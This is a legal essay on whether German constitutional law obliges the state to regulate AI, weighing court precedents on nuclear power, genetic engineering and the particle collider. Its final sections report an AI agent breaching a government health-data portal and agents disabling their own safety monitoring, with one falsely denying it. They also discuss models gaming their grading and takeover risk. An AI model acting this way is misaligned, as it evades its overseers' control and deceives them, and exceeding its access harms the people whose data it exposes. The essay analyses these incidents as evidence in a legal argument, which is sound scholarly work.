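Suppose the Bundestag requires a licence for any AI model that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. An agency tests the model, and the developer may not sell or publish it without approval. (EU law might prevent Germany from passing such a law, but the example can show how the balancing works.)

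A developer would challenge the law under the principle of proportionality. The licence must be suitable, meaning that the agency's tests need some prospect of finding dangerous abilities. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. A duty to notify the agency might be enough if the developer runs the model only on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model when a problem appears. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, so checking the model beforehand is easier to justify.

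Finally, the burden must be appropriate. Article 12(1) of the Basic Law protects occupational freedom but allows parliament to regulate how people practise their occupation. Article 5(3), which protects freedom of research, has no such clause, so parliament can restrict research only to protect other constitutional interests. Life and health are such interests, so the duty to protect them can help to justify a licence even if it does not require one. Parliament would still have to limit the burden on research, for instance by exempting university experiments that stay inside a laboratory. A licence for training models would be harder to justify than one for publishing them, because it would restrict the research itself.

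Now suppose that parliament has not introduced a licence, and existing law only requires developers to test their own models and report the results. Someone who fears cyberattacks on hospitals argues that this is not enough. The state has a concept of protection, and it may well be effective if developers test honestly. The second question does not lead to a licence either, because a licence burdens developers more than reporting does. But it could justify a smaller change. If the agency could choose the tests without burdening developers further, it would be hard to defend letting developers choose easy ones.

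The constitution could require the licence only under the third question. The complainant would have to show that the remaining danger is so serious that nobody can reasonably expect patients to accept it, and that no milder measure would reduce it enough. In most cases, parliament would therefore be free to introduce a licence for publishing powerful models or choose something else.

The legal scholar Karl-Eberhard Hain doubts that the corridor exists. He argues that if parliament may restrict developers only as far as protection requires, the minimum protection it owes is also the maximum it may impose. The licence example suggests otherwise. Parliament may aim for more safety than the constitutional minimum, and proportionality then limits the burden it can impose to reach that level.

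A greater weakness is that Calliess's second question would require judges to compare the existing law with alternatives that parliament never adopted, which is the kind of judicial power the dissenters feared. His test is also a scholarly proposal. The court usually asks only whether protection is plainly inadequate, while it reviews restrictions on freedom more closely. Calliess wants it to review both equally closely. At present, a developer who challenges a licensing requirement has a better chance than a citizen who demands one, and this protects developers' freedom more reliably than his test would.

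### The AI Act and the German implementing law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The bans on certain practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to cause them significant harm, have applied since February 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026), some took effect then, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU package of amendments, postponed others. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for areas such as employment and credit, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

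Germany has since passed a law to implement the Act, known as the KI-MIG. The Bundestag debated the government's bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and the law entered into force on 29 July (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*). It gives a central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications and energy networks, which now has new supervisory tasks and is also supposed to promote innovation. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in one agency but called for the authorities to build up capacity quickly.

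These laws make it harder to argue that Germany has done nothing about AI. The postponed rules do not protect anyone yet, but after the IT security case a complainant would be wise to discuss them too. They could more easily argue that the agency lacks the staff or expertise to enforce the rules, because Calliess counts effective enforcement as part of the duty.

### What Germany may still regulate

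The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly and takes precedence over conflicting German law. According to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. The Act permits some stricter national rules, for instance to protect workers or limit remote biometric identification. It does not cover military uses, national security, or research and testing before a model reaches the market.

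A German licensing requirement for selling general-purpose models would very probably conflict with the Act, which already regulates these models and makes the European Commission responsible for supervising them. Germany has a better case for regulating dangerous experiments before a model reaches the market, although the recital also mentions development. The EU treaties leave little room for stricter national rules. To introduce them in a harmonised field, a member state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state, under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

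Ukrow sees more room for member states to regulate AI for purposes unrelated to the internal market, such as protecting democratic debate. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, he argued that its legal bases do not give the EU exclusive power over AI. He also expected that the Act would neither automatically displace the German states' rules on protecting minors in the media nor prevent new ones.

Within Germany, power is also divided between the federation and the states. Ukrow holds that each has to fulfil the duty to protect in its own fields, and media law belongs largely to the states. The triage rule failed because the federation had no power to make it.

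### Which court reviews gaps in EU law

If the AI Act leaves a question to the member states, Germany is responsible for any gap in protection. The Federal Constitutional Court then primarily applies the Basic Law, as it explained in a 2019 decision on the right to be forgotten. If EU law fully determines the question, the court applies the EU Charter instead, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can declare the AI Act invalid. Since 1986 the German court has refrained from reviewing EU law against the Basic Law's fundamental rights as long as the EU generally guarantees comparable protection, and a single gap in the AI Act would hardly change this.

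Individuals can rarely challenge an EU law directly before the Court of Justice. In *Carvalho* (2021), several families demanded stricter EU climate targets, and the Court dismissed their action because the legislation did not affect them individually. People who fear harm from AI would face the same obstacle. A German court could ask the Court of Justice whether a provision of the Act is valid, but striking down a provision for being too weak would not create a stronger one.

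Ukrow considers the opposite situation, in which a German state wants to protect people and the EU stops it. His example is a state that wants to prevent AI from narrowing the information that minors receive. If the EU claimed that the AI Act had already settled the matter, it would indirectly affect a right under the EU Charter and, Ukrow argues, would have to justify doing so. The complaint would then be about an act of the EU, which is usually easier to challenge than a failure to legislate.

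The argument is convincing where the AI Act barely addresses the danger, because the Court of Justice could then interpret the Act narrowly and leave room for the national rule. It is weaker where the EU has weighed the same danger and chosen a lower level of protection, because the EU can point to that choice and to its interest in uniform rules. Ukrow holds that the state must also seek effective protection at European and international level, for instance through negotiations and treaties. If the EU prevails, Germany could therefore still press for stricter AI rules when the EU next amends the Act.

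### The Ramstein judgment and AI from abroad

National borders raise a similar problem. The United States uses a satellite relay station at its air base in Ramstein, in south-western Germany, to control armed drones abroad. People whose relatives died in a drone strike in Yemen in August 2012 wanted Germany to stop the United States from using the base for such strikes. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in its judgment of 15 July 2025, which Frau and Brunner (2026) analyse in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*.

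The court held that Germany has a general mandate to uphold fundamental human rights and the core rules of international humanitarian law, even when events occur partly abroad. Individuals can invoke this mandate only once it becomes a specific duty, which can also protect foreigners in other countries. The court set two conditions for this duty when another state causes the danger. First, there must be a "sufficient connection" (Newsday, 2025) to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight. Second, there must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate international rules that protect life.

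The complaint failed because the court saw no such danger. It found the American interpretation of international law tenable and gave considerable weight to the German government's legal view. Frau and Brunner think the court treated the relay station's central role as a sufficient connection, but they consider the requirement of a specific contribution vague.

In February 2026 the court relied on the judgment when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) quotes the court as finding that parliament and government had created "a general framework of protection" against the risks. The article argues that this framework does not work in practice. ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* criticises the decision for leaving endangered people without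 an effective remedy. The German government could similarly defend its AI policy by pointing to the AI Act and the new supervisory agency.

The Ramstein conditions could apply if a German company supplied AI that another state used to select targets, especially if the German government had approved the export. They fit poorly if a company in California develops a model that endangers people in Germany. The court required a connection to German state authority because the victims lived in Yemen and another state had killed them. People in Germany live under German state authority, and the climate decision confirmed that the state must protect them from dangers that largely arise abroad. The requirement of systematic violations of international law concerns the conduct of states, and a private company can endanger people without any such violation.

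Frau and Brunner nevertheless think that the general mandate could extend to social media, because users depend on powerful technology companies and often cannot protect themselves. The same reasoning would cover many people who use AI, wherever the company has its headquarters. In practice, however, Germany has little control over how a developer abroad trains a model. It can regulate how people use the model in Germany, as far as EU law permits, but it can influence training mainly through negotiations or conditions for access to the European market.

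## How certain a danger must be before the state has to act

Supporters and critics of a constitutional duty to regulate AI disagree most about dangers that are uncertain but could be catastrophic. Vöneky argues that states must prevent such catastrophes even if they are unlikely, whereas Eifert thinks that uncertainty widens parliament's discretion. German courts have decided similar disputes about nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, mobile phone masts and a particle collider.

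### Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich

In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The state's higher administrative court worried about how large-scale use of plutonium would affect public safety and civil rights. It thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

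In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It held that only parliament may decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision affects people's freedom and living conditions so deeply. Parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors, and it could leave the details of safety to the authorities. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of current science and technology, so the requirements became stricter as knowledge advanced. The court thought rigid statutory safety rules would protect people less well.

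The court also addressed residual risk, the risk that remains after all practicable precautions. The Act allowed the authorities to license a reactor even if nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it had to be.

Nobody could yet say whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful, and the court left that judgment to parliament and the government. But it required all state organs to make every effort to recognise dangers in time where reasonable doubts exist, and parliament to act if a danger later becomes probable. The responsible political organs decide whether a danger has become probable, which makes this duty hard to enforce in court.

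The reactor never went into operation. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished it in 1985 but could not get an operating licence because the state's governing party wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

In 1979 the court rejected a complaint by a woman who lived near the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant, which was then under construction. But it held that an authority can violate the right to life and physical integrity by ignoring procedural rules that parliament made to protect people at risk. *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex Verfahrensmaessige Vorkehrungen* (2021), a legal opinion published by Germany's nature conservation agency (BfN), quotes the rationale that, because an accident could do so much damage, the licensing procedure itself must be likely to produce correct safety decisions.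 Otherwise the area between law and technology could become a "legal no man's land".

Mülheim-Kärlich went offline in 1988 because of problems with its building permit. Procedural protection of this kind is less useful against an AI model that a developer can release without a licence, because the people at risk have no licensing procedure to take part in.

### Genetic engineering and mobile phone masts

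The Administrative Court of Hesse, in Kassel, took Kalkar's point about parliament much further in 1989. The chemical company Hoechst was building a plant to make human insulin by genetic engineering, and a group of citizens sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court ordered Hoechst to stop construction immediately. It held that nobody could build or operate such plants "as long as the Parliament does not specifically allow the use of gene technology".

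The law had a gap. Three Green members of the Bundestag, Hensel, Garbe and Rust (1990), noted in *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* that the only substantial statutory rule in force was a 1988 amendment requiring public participation in licensing. They also quoted regional authorities in Hesse that admitted in 1987 that they lacked the expertise to assess such projects. The Greens wanted stricter rules, but one of their examples shows that Hoechst was under some supervision, because the licensing authority had imposed a higher safety level on the insulin plant than the federal expert commission considered necessary.

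Lawyers criticised the Kassel court for reversing the relationship between freedom and prohibition by inferring a ban from parliament's silence. Under the rule of law, private parties may do what no law forbids. Calliess explains that the state needs a statutory basis to interfere with a fundamental right, while people do not have to justify exercising it. The Kalkar decision does not support the Kassel court's inference, because in that case the Atomic Energy Act itself required a licence.

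Parliament ended the dispute by passing the Genetic Engineering Act in 1990. If courts applied the Kassel reasoning to AI, parliament would have to permit any sufficiently dangerous new kind of system before companies could use it. The decision is weak authority for such a requirement, since it came from one state's administrative court, and the AI Act now regulates AI.

In 2002 a three-judge chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about radiation from a mobile phone mast. The complainant considered the official limits too lax, but there was no reliable scientific evidence that radiation below them was harmful. The chamber held that the state need not take precautions against purely hypothetical dangers. It also left the assessment of disputed science mainly to the executive, which can monitor and evaluate research better than a court.

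In the case on genetically modified crops, decided on 24 November 2010, the state of Saxony-Anhalt complained that parliament had done too much rather than too little. It challenged amendments to the Genetic Engineering Act, including a public register of fields where such crops grew and rules making growers liable if modified material spread to neighbouring farms. The court upheld the amendments, holding that parliament did not have to wait for scientific proof of harm because the long-term effects were still unclear and might be irreversible. Kluth (2012) criticises the court's reasoning in part of a book on the case.

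The two rulings are consistent because the court asked in 2002 whether the constitution required stricter rules, and in 2010 whether it allowed them. Parliament may therefore regulate an uncertain danger long before the constitution requires it to.

### The particle collider

The most relevant precedent for catastrophic AI risk is a decision of 18 February 2010 on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. It was built by CERN, a research organisation that Germany runs with other European states. A German woman living in Zurich feared that its collisions would create miniature black holes, which would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany to use its influence in CERN to limit the experiments to energies that older accelerators had already reached.

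Most physicists saw no danger, for reasons that did not all depend on the same theory. They doubted that the collider would produce black holes, and expected any that appeared to evaporate at once. Even if the black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm. Certain dense stars also could not exist if such black holes could destroy celestial bodies.

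The Federal Constitutional Court (2010), again sitting as a chamber, refused to accept her complaint, but first set out principles that favour people who warn of catastrophes. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the less probable it must be before the state has to act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, such harm must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. If there is a comprehensible way in which catastrophic harm could occur, and scientists are discussing this possibility or experts cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions, or stop contributing to the risk if it is doing so.

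The complaint failed because the complainant had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. In the chamber's view, someone who warns of a danger must address the evidence against it and must not contradict the accepted background knowledge of the field. Some of her supporting ideas had never been published or worked out even in outline. A complainant also may not invent a chain of events that nobody can test independently, because people could then stop any research project by making up a warning to fit it.

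The complainant could not make up for the lack of a coherent account by pointing to the size of the disaster. The chamber let the size of the harm affect how probable it must be only once someone had coherently explained how it could occur. This prevents complainants from strengthening a weak case by imagining something worse, which they could do if a court simply multiplied probability by harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in Germany would then count as much as the certain death of about 80 people.

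The chamber also explained why the nuclear cases were different. Nobody disputed that reactors contained deadly radioactivity, so the only question was whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the government denied that there was any danger.

The decision should be used as a precedent with some caution. A chamber applies principles that the full senates have settled, and this chamber relied mainly on the two nuclear rulings. Its generous statements about catastrophic harm did not affect the outcome, because the complaint had already failed for lack of a coherent account. No German complainant has yet won a case by relying on those statements.

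### The rule the cases support

The cases support a sliding scale, in which the required probability of harm falls as the possible harm grows. This scale applies only once someone has given an explanation of how the harm could occur that experts can examine. What the state must do also depends on how much is known.

| State of knowledge | What the state must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is undisputed, but people disagree about whether it is controllable | Keep the probability of harm as low as possible, and lower still for graver harm | Nuclear reactors |
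| Experts discuss a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or cannot fully exclude it | Take suitable precautions, and stop contributing to the risk itself | No successful complaint so far |
| There are reasonable doubts about whether harm will follow | Make every effort to recognise the danger early | Long-term effects of breeder technology |
| Nobody can give a coherent account of how the harm would occur | Nothing, because this is residual risk | The particle collider |

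None of these rulings gives a figure for the required probability. The court also leaves the assessment of the evidence to parliament and the government, as long as they consider all tenable scientific findings. They do not have to follow every opinion, but they have a heightened responsibility when they base decisions on uncertain forecasts. The chamber in the collider case required them to gather as much information as possible.

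### Harms that AI has already caused

If AI has already harmed people, the complainant does not need a forecast to show that the danger exists. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". A similar breach at a German health insurer would show that unauthorised access by an AI agent is not purely hypothetical.

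In its Kalkar decision, the Federal Constitutional Court used the term "residual risk" for accidents that remain conceivable after every practicable precaution. The state could not easily dismiss foreseeable and avoidable harm from an AI system as residual risk. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system regularly misses tumours in patients with a rare condition, and more representative training data would fix this. The state might still defend its rules, for instance because the system saves more patients than it harms, but it would have to weigh that benefit against the harm.

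The dispute would therefore mainly concern whether existing protection is adequate, and the lenient evident-inadequacy test would often favour the state. A complainant would also have to show that the AI system caused the harm, which is easier after a data breach than after discrimination by a scoring system.

### Loss of control over AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. For this to happen, developers would have to build systems capable of evading human control, training would have to give some of them harmful aims, and people would have to fail to notice or intervene in time. A complainant would need to support each of these premises.

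OpenAI has published evidence that bears on the second and third. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

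These cases show that agents can interfere with the safeguards meant to control them, but not that an agent wanted to escape control or could have resisted a determined attempt to shut it down. OpenAI still discovered and described what had happened. The incidents are therefore good evidence that monitoring can fail, but much weaker evidence that such failures could lead to a permanent loss of control.

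Some leading researchers consider the larger danger substantial. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. But he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

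These estimates are personal judgments. Nobody can check a figure of 10 percent against a record of past cases, as an engineer can with the failure rate of a valve, because no such record exists. The legal value of the estimates lies mainly in the reasons behind them. Christiano's concern about training, for example, involves a mechanism that researchers can test on existing models, even if they cannot yet test whether it would lead to a takeover.

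Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. Writing before the 2026 incidents, they observed that most experts who warn of this threat say nobody can discount it, but do not call it highly probable. Christiano's estimate of the risk is considerably higher.

Sceptics can also cite *AI going rogue?*, a 2026 review in the journal AI and Ethics of the tacit assumptions behind arguments for existential risk. It came out of a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology project on the debate, described on ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. Such a review can help a government defend itself, because an argument that depends on an unstated and doubtful premise may not be coherent. But exposing an assumption does not refute it, so the government would still have to explain which premise is wrong, and the complainant could respond with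 evidence such as the monitoring incidents.

The research is also relevant to the duty to recognise dangers early. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the project, so the government could cite it as proof that it takes the question seriously. But the project ran only from 2024 to 2025, and according to its description, there are no consistent approaches for assessing existential risks from AI. If the government had stopped looking for dangers when the project ended, it would have missed the incidents of 2026.

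### How AI differs from the collider

Warnings about AI, like those about the collider, predict a disaster beyond anything experts have observed, and critics of both can object that no reassurance will ever satisfy believers. A complaint that merely cited the possible extinction of humanity and demanded that the government disprove it would fail for the same reason as the Zurich complaint.

But expert opinion on AI differs from expert opinion in the CERN case. According to the chamber, even the few scientists who thought a disaster at CERN possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most of the others considered the underlying premises impossible. In AI, researchers who work on the systems themselves give reasons why control could fail, and no comparable majority has ruled this out. When someone in Hubinger's position estimates the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent,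 it is hard to maintain that scientists have practically excluded it.

Physicists could also point to billions of years of natural cosmic-ray collisions, whereas nobody has experience with AI systems that exceed human abilities in all areas. Existing models provide some evidence, but their good behaviour would not prove that more capable ones are safe.

AI is closer to the nuclear cases in one respect. OpenAI itself reports that its agents sometimes evade monitoring, so this smaller problem is undisputed. People disagree about how serious it could become and whether developers can contain it. The nuclear danger was still better established, because everyone already knew that radioactivity could kill people on a large scale.

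A complaint about loss of control could therefore meet the requirement that the collider complaint did not, if it set out its premises, supported them with experiments and incidents, and answered the main objections. It would still have to overcome the separate procedural obstacles that defeated the complaint about IT security flaws.

### Whom expert disagreement helps

Disagreement among experts helps the complainant show a danger if the experts give reasons that others can examine. The chamber did not require most scientists to share a warning. When the possible harm is catastrophic, serious scientific discussion of a comprehensible possibility can be enough to oblige the state to take suitable precautions. Isolated warnings are not enough, but the concerns about AI are no longer isolated.

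The same disagreement helps parliament when the court reviews its decisions. If experts cannot agree on how likely a loss of control is, judges have no good basis for replacing parliament's estimate with their own, and they cannot easily say which precaution is adequate. A parliament that accepts the more optimistic view and requires testing and incident reports may be acting within its discretion, even if Christiano would consider this reckless.

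Parliament cannot use disagreement among experts as a reason to do nothing. It must consider the serious warnings along with the reassurances, and review its position when new evidence appears. The judgment on genetically modified crops allows it to regulate more strictly before the experts agree.
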